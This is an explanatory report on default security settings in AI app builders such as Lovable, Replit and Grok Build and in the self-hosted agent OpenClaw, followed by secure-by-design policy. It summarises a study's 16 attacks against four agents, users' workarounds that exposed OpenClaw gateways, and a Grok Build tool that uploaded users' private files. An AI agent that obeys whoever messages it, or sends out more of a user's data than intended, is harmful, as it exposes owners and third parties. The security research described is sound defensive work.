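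## Lovable, Replit and other builders that published to the open web

Copilot Studio agents usually run inside a company that has an administrator. Many other tools let anyone sign up alone and build a complete web app with pages, a database and sometimes a language model. Lovable, from a Swedish start-up, is among the best known. Replit and Base44 compete with it, and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, launched a builder called Grok Build in July 2026.

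### From a request to a web address

The user asks for an app, such as a page where staff can book leave. The tool is itself an agent. Its model writes code, runs it, reads any errors and tries again until a working version appears beside the chat. People often call this "vibe coding". According to xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), Grok can build an app from a single message, on a phone or a computer, and the app can use xAI's models. An app whose model can call tools is an AI agent too.

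These vendors host the apps themselves, so amateurs no longer have to find a server before strangers can use their programs. Publishing in Lovable takes two clicks, according to its publishing guide. The first opens a dialog with a suggested web address and the audience "Visible to anyone with the link", and the second puts the app online. A builder can also ask Lovable in the chat to publish the app, and Lovable then asks for approval unless the builder has turned that step off.

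Some builders have made users' work public by default. On HeyBoss, every project starts out public and appears in a feed where other users can copy it, according to HeyBoss' *What is the difference between public & private projects?* Lovable's free projects also used to start out public.

### How Lovable's projects became public and then private

In April 2026 Lovable said it had wanted newcomers to browse other people's projects for ideas, as programmers do on the code-sharing site GitHub. A public project showed its code and the builder's whole conversation with the AI. Private projects required a paid plan.

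The conversation can be more sensitive than the app, because people paste in error messages, describe how their business works and sometimes share passwords.

In May 2025 Lovable let free users make projects private and stopped enterprise customers from making new ones public. Lovable's April 2026 statement says projects became private by default in December 2025, but its *Project visibility* page lists two steps. From 6 November 2025, only members of the builder's workspace could see new projects on any plan. In December, Lovable changed the default for workspaces that still had it set to public. November is therefore the better date for most new projects. The page also says that only paid workspaces could change visibility before November, which contradicts the claim that free users could make projects private from May.

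Lovable also made the chats private on projects that were still public. In February 2026, while reorganising its permissions system, it accidentally made them public again. A researcher reported the problem on 3 March through HackerOne, a company that handles reports of security flaws for other firms. HackerOne's reviewers closed such reports without passing them on, because they thought the chats were meant to be visible.

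On 20 April a researcher who posts as weezerOSINT disclosed that anyone with a free Lovable account could reach other customers' source code, database credentials, chats and customer data, according to The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*. Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach* reports that screenshots appear to confirm the researcher had read a project's full chat history, including people's names, email addresses and dates of birth.

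Lovable first replied that it "did not suffer a data breach". It blamed unclear documentation and said that showing the code of public projects was intentional. Later that evening it apologised and accepted that pointing to the documentation had not been enough. On 22 April it removed the public option and restricted every remaining public project to its workspace.

### The default, the word "public" and the older projects

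Lovable stressed that users had always been able to make projects private, but Techzine notes that not everyone had this option in the past. By Lovable's own account, free users couldn't make projects private until May 2025. They could leave the public default only by paying, so research on why people keep defaults doesn't explain their exposure.

Many Lovable users thought "public" meant that others could see their finished app but not the chat used to build it, and Lovable has called that reading reasonable. A safer default would not have helped someone who chose "public" to show off an app and so exposed a password that was in the chat.

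The word "private" can also mislead. Lovable's *Does project visibility affect who can visit my published app?* answers "No". Project visibility covers the code, the chat and unpublished work, while a separate setting controls who can visit the live app. Someone who hears that Lovable is now private by default could easily publish a staff directory and assume that only colleagues can open it.

The new default also did not change older projects. The researcher tested two projects by the same developer. Lovable's system refused access to one created in April 2026 but returned all the source code of an older one, which the developer had edited ten days earlier. The researcher concluded that Lovable had added checks for new projects only. But the same rule may have applied to both, since the new project was probably private and the older one still public.

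Amazon and Microsoft also left older accounts on old settings for years, partly because tightening those settings could break something. Lovable had less excuse, because a published app keeps running when its code and chat become private. It restricted the remaining public projects within two days of the researcher's post. If it had done so in November, the February mistake would have exposed few chats or none.

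### What Red Access found

Lovable's November and April changes applied to projects, not published apps. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (7 May 2026) reported that the Israeli security company Red Access had found 380,000 publicly accessible assets made with tools from Lovable, Replit, Base44 and the web-hosting company Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Red Access's chief executive, Dor Zvi, said the team found the assets while looking for "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval.

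All four companies let users host apps on the company's own web domain by default, so the team could search for the apps without hacking. The team entered those domains into Google and Bing along with other search terms, according to PPC Land's *Vibe-coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data to the open web*.

Axios checked several of the apps itself. One held a Brazilian bank's internal financial information, and another held a British cabinet supplier's full conversations with its customers. Red Access also found conversations with patients at a children's care facility, and a hospital app with summaries of doctor-patient conversations. These leaks harm patients and customers who never chose the tool.

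The totals are less certain than the examples. Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data* quotes a WIRED report that describes more than 5,000 apps with almost no security, around 40% of which exposed sensitive data. That would be about 2,000 apps, well below the 5,000 in Axios's report. WIRED and Axios may have counted different things, since corporate and personal data overlap only in part, but "thousands" is safer than either number.

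Many of the 380,000 assets must be shops, portfolios and games whose makers wanted visitors, so the total doesn't measure a failure of defaults. Even on the higher count, only about 1.3% held sensitive corporate data. Red Access said some of the tools made apps public unless users changed a setting, but the published figures don't separate people who left the setting alone from people who chose "public". The search also missed any exposed app that Google and Bing had not indexed.

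### The vendors' replies

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, complained that Red Access had given the company only 24 hours' notice and no list of affected users. Lovable said the report it received contained no web addresses or technical details to investigate. Blake Brodie, a spokesperson for Base44's parent company Wix, said Red Access had deliberately withheld the addresses, and that the owners of two of the apps had chosen to make those apps public. Netlify did not respond to Axios.

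The complaint about missing addresses is fair, because a vendor can't examine or close an app it can't identify. But the vendors host these apps and could have run the same searches themselves, as Microsoft could have done with its portals.

Masad also defended Replit's design. He said that users choose whether an app is public or private, so it is "expected behavior" for public apps to be reachable, and that users can change the setting at any time "with a single click".

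Replit's *Private deployments* describes a choice of audience at the moment of publishing, so the setting is easy to find. But the default had a large effect in the organ-donation experiment, where one click was also enough to change it. Builders who don't know that their app is open won't think to change the setting, and making an app private later does not retrieve what strangers have already copied.

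Replit makes apps private by default in an organisation's workspace and public by default in a personal one. This makes sense in general, since a hobbyist's game is more likely to need an audience than a company's stock list. It works badly for shadow AI, because an employee who builds a tool without telling the IT department will probably use a personal account, where an app containing company data would be public by default.

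### The rules inside the database

Restricting who can open an app does not always protect its data, because access to the data is controlled separately. In many of these apps, code in the visitor's browser sends requests straight to a database, which may be hosted by the company Supabase. These requests need a key, which anyone who opens the page can copy from its code. The database therefore needs its own rules for what each person may see.

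Row-level security does this through rules, stored in the database, that determine who may read or change each row of a table. For a leave-booking app, one rule might be to return a row only if its employee number belongs to the logged-in user. Without a working rule, a visitor can take the key, write their own request and receive the whole table, even if the page shows only one person's leave. Marta, the HR worker in the earlier example, could not discover this flaw by trying out the app, because it would work correctly for anyone who used it as she intended.

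In 2025 the public catalogue of software flaws listed a weakness in apps made with Lovable as CVE-2025-48757. The apps' access rules were too weak to stop strangers from reading or changing database tables without logging in. Lovable disputed the entry, arguing that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their own app's data. Cloud companies make the same shared-responsibility argument, but here Lovable's own software had written the inadequate rules for customers who may never have heard of them.

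Lovable now looks for such mistakes automatically when a builder opens the publish dialog. It checks the database rules and flags any app that offers tools to other agents without a login. If the app uses Lovable's built-in database and has critical problems, a second dialog lists up to three of them, with buttons to review them, try to fix them or publish anyway.

Lovable's *Privacy and security settings* describes a control that blocks publication until the builder has fixed or dismissed every critical finding from these checks. Lovable recommends the control for every workspace but turns it on by default only in new Enterprise workspaces. Automatic repair of common database mistakes is also off by default, and it uses credits that customers pay for.

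Lovable may worry that false alarms would stop beginners from launching their first app. That concern is reasonable for minor warnings but weaker for findings that Lovable rates as critical, especially since the builder can still dismiss a finding. With the block off, a beginner can put the app online just by pressing "Publish anyway", and the studies of permission prompts suggest that many people will.

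A login page doesn't solve the problem either. The security company Claroc asked Grok Build for a customer list for a sales team of four. The app had a Google login but didn't check whether the user belonged to the team, so someone with a Google account and no invitation could read, edit and delete the customer records.

### Grok Build

That test was part of a wider investigation, which Claroc published on 10 November 2026. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) summarises the results. Claroc tried 43,551 web addresses and found 37,571 live apps, and 35,578 of them (94.7%) opened without a login. These figures are better evidence than the Red Access totals because they include the number of apps that required a login, but they cover only the apps that Claroc could find.

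Most of the open apps were games, calculators or simple promotional pages. Claroc estimated that about one in ten held internal or sensitive information and that roughly 650 to 800 held private data. One app listed more than 3,500 hospital employees, and another held a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care. A timesheet app had 18 passwords in the code it sent to every visitor.

Staff at SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) and the social network X made 24 of the open apps. These included a sales map covering 594 customer accounts and an advertising proposal, marked confidential, to a US federal agency (Cornelißen, *Grok Build*, 2026).

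The problem was the default audience setting in the publishing step. Grok apps are private until their creator publishes them, and the creator can then choose "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" or "Only you". "Anyone with the link" was preselected in the paid account that Claroc used. The software worked as that setting describes, although *A Grok vibe-coding agent leaked sensitive SpaceXSI data* (Dent, 2026) calls the cause a flaw.

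The label makes the setting sound safer than it is, since people may assume that only those they send the link to will have it. Each Grok app has its own name under the domain grok.me. A browser looks up that name in the internet's address system before opening the app, and these lookups can leave records that other people can search. Claroc found apps in such records without being invited to them. Lookups don't include the part of an address after the first slash, so a vendor could make its links harder to find by putting the random part of the link there. But people could still forward the link, and search engines could still index it.

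SpaceXSI answered that apps stay private until their creators choose to publish them, and that its own employees' accounts start with "Only you" selected. Claroc agrees that creators have to publish deliberately, so the two descriptions are mostly consistent. Someone can choose to publish an app without ever considering who will be able to open it.

The point about employees doesn't help the company much. If it is right, SpaceXSI gave its own staff a safer default than at least one paying customer received. Staff must also have loosened the setting on 24 apps, or made some of them before the safer default existed or from other accounts, and SpaceXSI's reply doesn't make clear which. Replit and Lovable similarly reserve some of their stricter defaults for organisations or Enterprise customers. Those customers are the most likely to have an administrator who could have tightened the settings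 anyway, while a person working alone gets the looser default and has nobody to correct it.

Claroc first contacted SpaceXSI on 8 November, two days before publishing. SpaceXSI took down all 24 staff apps, but as of 12 November there was no report that it had changed the default for everyone or closed the other exposed apps. The team behind Muse, another AI product, responded more strongly in October. After a researcher found that address records could reveal some of Muse's shared pages, the team immediately turned off sharing, according to a post by David Singleton that Popular AI reproduces.

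About nine in ten of the open apps held nothing sensitive, which SpaceXSI could cite in defense of "Anyone with the link". But people are more likely to notice when an app is too private than when it is too open. A game's maker will soon hear from friends who can't open it, while someone who published a patient's briefing may never learn that strangers can read it.

Grok Build had an earlier privacy problem that did not involve publishing. In July 2026, its command-line tool, which programmers run on their own computers, could upload the whole folder in which they started it. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) quotes a user who said the tool had uploaded their login keys, a password database and private photos. The company disabled the feature and promised to delete the data.

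### Current defaults

The table separates unpublished work from published apps, because "private by default" often describes only the former.

| Platform | Who can see a new project | Who can open a published app | Date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | Members of the workspace | Anyone | Undated documentation, no older than April 2026 |
| Replit, personal workspace | Members of the workspace and invited people | Anyone | Undated documentation |
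| Replit, organisation workspace | Members of the workspace and invited people, subject to administrators' settings | Only people with access | Undated documentation |
| Grok Build | The creator | Anyone with the link, in the account Claroc tested; only the creator, for SpaceXSI staff | November 2026 |
| Netlify | Depends on the team's setting | Only the team, if it has "private by default" enabled | Undated documentation |
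| HeyBoss | Everyone, through a community feed | Not stated separately | Undated documentation |

It is unclear whether Base44 apps are public or private by default. Wix said two owners had "deliberately set" their apps to public, which suggests that Base44 apps start out private, but it was describing those two apps rather than the default.

Lovable's row also has an exception for preview links. By default, anyone who can edit a project can create a link that opens the unfinished app to people without a Lovable account, even if the company has limited its published apps to staff. These links expire after seven days on the Free and Pro plans, but builders on the Business and Enterprise plans can create links that never expire. Only Enterprise customers can turn the feature off, and existing links keep working until they expire or someone deletes them.

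## OpenClaw, an agent that users install and host themselves

Lovable, Replit and xAI host their customers' apps, so they can change a dangerous setting for everyone. Nobody can do that for OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people download and run on their own computers or on rented servers, often without an administrator. OpenClaw tests the case for vendor responsibility because it comes with default settings even though nobody sells it.

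A user connects OpenClaw to a language model and then to their own accounts. According to Fortune (2026), it can manage a calendar, shop online, read files and write emails, and the user can instruct it through a chat app such as WhatsApp. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, built it to "manage his digital life". The software is open source, so anyone may read, change and redistribute its code.

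The project began in November 2025 and became famous as Clawdbot, a pun on Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so the name changed to Moltbot on 27 January 2026 and to OpenClaw within days, according to Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May more than 366,000 people had starred it on GitHub, making it the site's sixth most-starred project. Stars are bookmarks, so the count measures interest rather than installations.

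OpenClaw now has a foundation. Its chief architect, Vincent Koc, joined Steinberger early on as a core maintainer, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw at one* (2026). Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a sponsor in September, as Watt announced in *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future* (2026).

### Was it open to the internet by default?

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, receives messages and passes them to the agent. It also provides a web control panel where the owner can chat with the agent and change its settings. The "bind" setting controls which connections the gateway accepts. With "loopback", it accepts connections only from the same computer, and with "lan", it accepts them from any network the computer is connected to, which for a rented server usually includes the internet.

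In February 2026 SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, reported that OpenClaw accepted connections from every network "out of the box". *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* (2026) checked the code of that month's version and found that the gateway uses loopback by default. The analysis is hardly neutral, since it rejects all 59 of the outside vulnerability claims it counts. But Censys also describes the default as local, and so does a security advisory in the database of GitLab, which makes programming tools.

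SecurityScorecard's claim does fit installations made with OpenClaw's Docker setup script. Many people run OpenClaw in a container, which keeps a program and its files separate from the rest of the computer, and Docker is the best-known tool for this. Inside a container, "the same computer" means only the container, so even a browser on the machine that runs it can't open a gateway on loopback. The setup script therefore chooses "lan", as OpenClaw's *Docker networking, providers, and storage* explains.

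The project was slow to document this clearly. In September 2026 OpenClaw's *Network exposure* still listed loopback as the only default. By October OpenClaw had added an exception for when the setting is missing and the software detects a container, in which case the gateway accepts connections from any network. OpenClaw's *Security* now calls such exceptions "deliberate and documented".

An ordinary installation was private by default, but the standard Docker setup was not. The Docker setting exposes an agent to the internet only if the machine is also reachable from outside. Since late January 2026, the gateway has also required a password or a token (a string of characters that works like a password) to start on an open setting. Before that, users could run it without a login.

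### How private installations became public

A private default works well on a laptop. But suppose Marta wants an always-on personal agent, so she rents a cheap server. With the gateway on loopback, she can't open the control panel from home. The project recommends an encrypted tunnel, but she would have to learn to set one up, and choosing "lan" is much easier.

João Cruz, a researcher at the security company Bitsight, followed this path in early 2026 and described it in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. A user who chose "lan" first got an error because the connection wasn't encrypted. The message named a setting that would turn the check off. OpenClaw then asked for a token, but it accepted the single letter "a".

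Other users kept loopback and added a reverse proxy, a program that forwards requests from the internet to the gateway. The gateway then treated every request as local, which could leave the control panel open to anyone. Cruz says these were the two most common workarounds Bitsight saw, and adds that online influencers were recommending cloud servers while warning that the agent had no guardrails.

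The maintainers have since made both workarounds harder. According to the current documentation, the gateway rejects visitors who arrive through a proxy on the same machine unless the owner has configured it. The gateway also refuses blank tokens and known example tokens copied from guides, and a security check warns about tokens shorter than 24 characters.

There is less evidence about ready-made setups from hosting companies. E2B, which rents out temporary cloud machines, publishes a quick start for OpenClaw that sets options labelled "insecure control UI flags" in its own comment. It requires a token, but if the user hasn't supplied one, the sample code uses "my-gateway-token", which anyone can read on the page. The sample machine shuts down after an hour, which limits the damage. The guide from Kunpeng, Huawei's server platform, instead tells users to choose loopback. It also warns that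 links to WhatsApp and WeChat may then stop working, so some users will probably ignore the advice.

At least 30% of the installations that Censys found appeared to be on Alibaba Cloud. A popular ready-made image with a loose setting could explain that, but so could thousands of people following the same tutorial, and Censys thinks the share partly reflects what its scanners can see. Users' own changes probably explain most of the early exposure outside Docker. Nobody has published a breakdown showing how much the Docker default added.

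### How many installations were exposed

Four organisations published figures on exposed OpenClaw systems in early 2026, but they counted different things. MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attacks, records that one researcher found the first few hundred control panels. Censys, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard each scanned the internet themselves. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports SecurityScorecard's February total.

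| Source | Date in 2026 | Number | What it counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE | 25 January | Hundreds | Control panels that one researcher found |
| Censys | 31 January | 21,639 | Web pages with the title of a Clawdbot or Moltbot control panel |
| Cruz (Bitsight) | 27 January to 8 February | More than 30,000 | Different installations seen on OpenClaw's usual port over 13 daily scans |
| Infosecurity Magazine (SecurityScorecard) | February | 40,214 | Installations at 28,663 internet addresses, identified by their icons, certificates and other traces |

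SecurityScorecard's count of exposed OpenClaw instances kept rising and soon passed 135,000, according to *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* attributes the growth to new users.

In all these counts, "exposed" means a stranger could reach the installation, not that they could use it. Censys found most of the control panels still required a token. Its search left out pages with the newest name, OpenClaw, so it missed some installations. Bitsight's figure is a total over 13 days, during which people were constantly starting and deleting servers, so fewer were online at any one time. Nobody knows how many private installations there were, so none of the figures shows what share of users exposed their agent.

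Even so, within weeks tens of thousands of people had made their agents reachable, and attackers were looking for these agents. Cruz quotes researchers who set up a decoy on OpenClaw's usual port and received the first probes within minutes.

Old versions were a large part of the problem. In SecurityScorecard's data, 78% of the exposed installations still had one of the software's two earlier names, so most of them probably lacked the stricter login rule. When Microsoft changed the default for Power Apps data feeds, the change reached every existing site, but OpenClaw's maintainers can only publish a safer version, which users must install themselves.

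### What the agent may do without asking

OpenClaw's default limits on outside access became stricter as the project grew. In January 2026 the maintainers released a version that blocks direct messages from strangers by default, and OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026) told users to install it as soon as possible. On most chat apps, a stranger who messages the agent now gets a pairing code, and the agent doesn't process the message.

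The permission defaults are much looser. The agent runs commands on its owner's computer without asking for approval, which OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about the user's experience. *SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis* said in February that a person had to confirm such actions by default. Either the maintainers loosened the setting afterwards or the analysis was wrong. When an installation has several agents, each can also read the others' conversations by default.

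OpenClaw's sandbox, a restricted area that limits which files and programs the agent can reach, is also off by default. According to OpenClaw's security policy, this is because the software assumes one trusted owner.

That assumption gives some reason to omit the approval step. The owner and the user are normally the same person, and the experiments described earlier found that people approve most prompts anyway. The assumption is a weaker reason to omit a sandbox, which protects the owner without asking them anything.

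### Tests of four agents

Pirch and colleagues, at two German research centres, tested OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite, Nanobot is written with as little code as possible, and Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a sandbox. The researchers used the recommended default settings wherever they could, because most people would use those.

They ran 16 attacks in five categories. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. Some attacks did not apply to agents that lacked the relevant feature, so the table shows successes out of the attacks that applied.

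| What the attacks tested | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the commands and code that add-ons run | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation between users and between add-ons | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Protection of the agent's program, settings and passwords | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Limits on contact with outsiders and websites | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
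| Protection of logs and security checks | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

OpenClaw failed every test. The third row shows the effect of a default most clearly, because the agents with a sandbox stopped nearly all of those attacks. Nanobot stopped all five, but its sandbox is also off by default because it works only on Linux. The researchers turned it on, as Nanobot's documentation recommends, so a user who kept the default settings would presumably have had less protection than the table suggests.

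A sandbox would not have prevented every failure. OpenClaw also failed 11 tests in the other categories, and NemoClaw still failed ten of them. Those weaknesses mostly come from the design. For example, all four agents let one user extract another user's conversations.

OpenClaw's maintainers could fairly object to part of this. In 11 of the 16 tests, the attacker was someone allowed to message the agent. The maintainers state plainly that anyone who can message an agent can use its powers, and that people who don't trust one another need separate installations. An owner who follows that rule avoids many of these attacks. The other five tests used a malicious add-on, which even a careful owner working alone could install by mistake. Pirch and colleagues note that the security service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious add-ons in February 2026.

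The main runs also used a single open-weight language model, and a different one might have refused more often. When the researchers repeated the IronClaw tests with two commercial models, most attacks still worked, although some needed different wording.

Pirch and colleagues draw on their choice of settings to argue that "security should not depend on user expertise" and that a system should therefore be secure by default. They say a cautious user could have made these agents safer, but only with expert knowledge that an average user can't reasonably be expected to have. *Security*, by contrast, tells OpenClaw's users, "Run on those defaults and you are in good shape."

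### Who sets the default when nobody sells the software

OpenClaw's maintainers set the defaults in the original code, so they decide more than anyone else. They have never claimed that the software suits everyone. In early 2026 Steinberger wrote that "most non-techies should not install this", and the setup screen carried a stern security warning, which the maintainers strengthened in the 30 January release (OpenClaw, 2026). A copy of the project's security policy describes OpenClaw as "a labor of love" with no budget to pay people who report flaws.

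The maintainers expect a lot from users. According to *Security trust model*, an owner should first decide who can talk to the agent, then limit where it can act, and assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model. They write that most failures happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked." The security policy puts exposure to the public internet out of scope, so the maintainers don't treat a report of it as a flaw in OpenClaw. They provide a command that checks an installation for risky settings and can fix some of them, but the owner has to know it exists.

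It seems reasonable for a hobbyist who gives away unfinished software to tell beginners to stay away, and such a person often has fewer legal duties than a company. The warning is harder to rely on now that the project has a foundation and corporate sponsors. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports that OpenClaw 2.0 made installation simpler in September 2026. Easier installation will attract more of the people Steinberger warned off.

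Anyone who repackages OpenClaw can keep or replace the maintainers' defaults. ops-library's *OpenClaw Deploy*, an independent installer, runs OpenClaw in a container but lets only the host machine connect to it unless the user adds a proxy. This keeps other machines out while avoiding the problem that led the maintainers to choose "lan". E2B's quick start loosens access instead, and anyone who copies it gets E2B's settings, whatever the maintainers recommend.

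Companies that repackage the agent can go further. Nvidia, for example, added a sandbox without changing OpenClaw itself. These companies have paid staff and often paying customers, so they resemble an ordinary vendor much more than the volunteers do. Red Hat says its aims in sponsoring the foundation include governance and security while agents are running, which would give it a reason to press for stricter settings.

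For most users, the default comes from whoever last packaged the software before installation. A packager that loosens a setting should answer for that change, while the maintainers remain responsible for the settings everyone else inherits, including the missing sandbox. But people like Marta follow a video and type in the unsafe setting themselves. No hosting company or installer is involved, so only the maintainers can protect them, as they did when they made the gateway refuse to start without a login.

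## Secure-by-design policy: from CISA's pledge to the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The companies and volunteers described so far chose their defaults with few legal limits. Since 2023, governments have tried to influence such choices before harm occurs, first by advising software makers and then by passing laws. Separate rules cover compensation after harm.

### Loosening guides instead of hardening guides

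CISA, the American government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published advice for software makers in April 2023 and expanded it that October. The NSA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries joined CISA in publishing the longer version, *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*.

The agencies call a product "secure by design" if its maker built it to give reasonable protection against attackers. To be "secure by default", it must arrive in its safer configuration at no extra charge. Secure by default is strictly part of secure by design, but the distinction is useful because well-written code doesn't protect data if the starting settings are loose, as in 2021, when people could read Power Apps lists without breaking any code.

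Many vendors deal with loose settings by publishing a hardening guide, a list of changes customers should make to protect themselves. The agencies say that many customers don't know these guides exist, and that some guides assume the reader is very experienced in security. Attackers can also read them to learn which weak settings to look for. And every customer has to do the same work separately, which the agencies say "simply doesn't scale".

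They recommend the reverse, a "loosening guide". The product arrives with its protections on, and the guide explains in plain language which ones a customer might relax and the risk of each change. For Marta's agent, one entry might explain that switching to her own login would let every user see whatever she can see. Microsoft's February 2026 list of ten common mistakes is closer to a hardening guide, since most of it tells customers what to tighten.

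The main advantage of a loosening guide over a hardening guide is that people who never read it keep the safe setting instead of the unsafe one. But a builder whose agent won't work will look for the setting to relax, and may find it in an error message or a video before reaching the guide. Many OpenClaw users opened their agents to the internet this way.

The agencies also want a customer's senior executives to decide when to trade security for something else. That is realistic when a company buys one large system, but less realistic when its staff build hundreds of small agents and decide how login works for each one. The guidance does not clearly cover someone like Marta, who is neither the manufacturer nor an executive.

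Three other recommendations bear directly on the products in earlier sections:

- Vendors should not charge extra for protection, just as carmakers include seat belts in every new car. Lovable fell short of this when only paying customers could make a project private.
- After a break-in, a vendor should not merely point out that the customer had left a protection off. It should explain whether the protection would have helped and consider turning it on for everyone. Microsoft's first answer to UpGuard, that open portals were "by design", did neither.
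- Vendors should watch how customers set up products in practice. Pluto Security and Red Access did some of this work from outside, with much less data than the vendors have.

The agencies partly answer the objection that a vendor can't know what each customer needs. They suggest templates for different levels of risk and recommended permissions for different jobs, such as letting a doctor see every patient record but a scheduler only what they need to book appointments. An agent builder could similarly offer one template for public information and another for staff records. Someone would still have to pick the right template, but that is easier than judging a dozen settings.

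They go further in one passage, writing that ideally "a setting should not exist" and the secure behaviour should be built in. This works for encryption, which nobody has a good reason to turn off, but not for an agent's login, because scheduled agents and chat agents need different logins.

The guidance explicitly covers makers of AI software, but it is not binding. The agencies also concede that smaller manufacturers may struggle to follow much of it.

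### What the pledge achieved

In May 2024 CISA asked companies for a public commitment. CISA announced that 68 software makers had signed its Secure by Design pledge, which gave each of them a year to show measurable progress on seven goals. The Record's *CISA’s Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress* lists them:

1. expand multi-factor authentication
2. reduce default passwords
3. eliminate whole categories of software flaws
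4. get more customers to install security updates
5. publish a policy for people who report flaws
6. publish detailed reports of flaws
7. give customers the data they need to investigate break-ins

The first two goals of CISA's pledge deal most directly with defaults, but neither covers who can open an app or what an agent may do. A company could make progress on all seven goals while its agent builder published everything to the open web and let agents run every tool without asking for approval.

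By the autumn of 2024, 248 companies had signed CISA's pledge. Jack Cable, who helped lead the programme, told The Record that perhaps 15 had published reports showing concrete progress, and that this had exceeded expectations. He praised Microsoft for extending multi-factor authentication and the security company Fortinet for requiring automatic security updates.

Some signers of CISA's pledge changed their defaults. Okta (2025), which sells login software, reports that from August 2024 all new login policies for its administrators' console required multi-factor authentication. It also began, by default, tying an administrator's session to the internet address used at sign-in, which makes a stolen session harder to use elsewhere.

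It is hard to tell how much of this the pledge caused, because the companies wrote their own reports and nobody compared them with similar companies that had not signed. Microsoft had already been extending multi-factor authentication since 2019. Cable claimed only that the pledge let companies make gradual improvements faster than before.

Cable said CISA would not remove companies that did nothing. Instead, a web page would link to every progress report so that anyone could see which companies had not published one. An undated copy of that page, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports*, lists only ten companies, including Microsoft and AWS. Okta is missing even though it published a full report, so a company's absence from the page doesn't prove that it did nothing. CISA also says on the page that it does not enforce the pledge or verify that companies keep it.

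### The programme after 2024

According to Cybersecurity Dive, CISA first wanted firmer commitments in the pledge but compromised after executives pushed back. Some companies complained that the agency was trying to regulate software without the authority. In March 2025 the software trade group BSA asked the White House to end "quasi-regulatory actions in cybersecurity", though it did not name the programme.

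Cable left at the end of the Biden administration. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports that the programme's other two leaders, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, resigned in April 2025, when about 300 firms had signed the pledge. CISA's acting director said that the agency's approach would "evolve" but that it remained committed to the principles. Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026) reports that more than a third of CISA's staff left in 2025 through layoffs, buyouts and early retirement.

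Companies still kept signing the pledge. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* puts the total at 367 by 2026. But the number of signers means little if nobody checks what they do.

The government also gave up one way of using its own purchases to put pressure on vendors. A Biden-era rule had required federal agencies to obtain a form from software producers attesting that the producers followed secure development practices. The White House budget office withdrew that requirement on 23 January 2026, according to Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026). The budget director's memo, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), states that each agency head is ultimately responsible for the security of the software on the agency's network. Agencies may still set their own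 demands, but the memo puts more of the burden on buyers, while CISA had wanted to shift it to makers.

Lord and Zabierek have continued their work outside government, launching a non-profit, the Software Safety Institute, on 9 November 2026. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) argue that responsibility belongs with whoever is best placed to prevent harm, "which means the makers of software". This is plainly right for a coding flaw, since customers usually can't repair the code. It needs more argument for the choice of an agent's audience or login, because the employer's knowledge of the agent's purpose matters too.

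### How default passwords became a legal matter

The simplest default that lawmakers have regulated is the password a device ships with. Manufacturers used to ship thousands of cameras and routers with the same password, such as "admin". In 2016 a program called Mirai spread to devices like these by trying about 60 common username and password combinations. Its operators used the captured devices to overwhelm other computers with traffic, and one attack made several large websites unreachable for hours.

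California responded with a law, which took effect in January 2020, requiring makers of connected devices to give them reasonable security features. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, the maker meets this requirement by giving each device its own password or by making the user create a new one before first use. A company could still use a shared password, but it would have to show that its device was reasonably secure anyway.

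The UK's rules, in force since 29 April 2024, are stricter. Passwords on consumer devices that connect to the internet or a network must be unique to each product or chosen by the user. Unique passwords can't follow an easily guessed series, such as a number that goes up by one with each device. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

Both laws accept two remedies. A product can come with a unique password, which is a safer default, or it can make the user set one. The second remedy is an active choice, meaning that there is no default and the person must choose before going on. Active choice suits passwords because almost anyone can make one up. It would suit Marta's login screen less well because she doesn't know how the options differ.

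Default passwords were also easy to regulate because no customer benefits from having the same password as every other customer, and an inspector can check for shared passwords by buying two devices and comparing them. A rule against public agents would forbid useful ones, such as a museum's visitor guide, along with harmful ones, such as an agent that exposes a staff directory.

Neither law covers the agent builders, because both apply to physical devices. The same mistake has recurred in software. For example, E2B published a sample token for OpenClaw.

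### The duty in the Cyber Resilience Act

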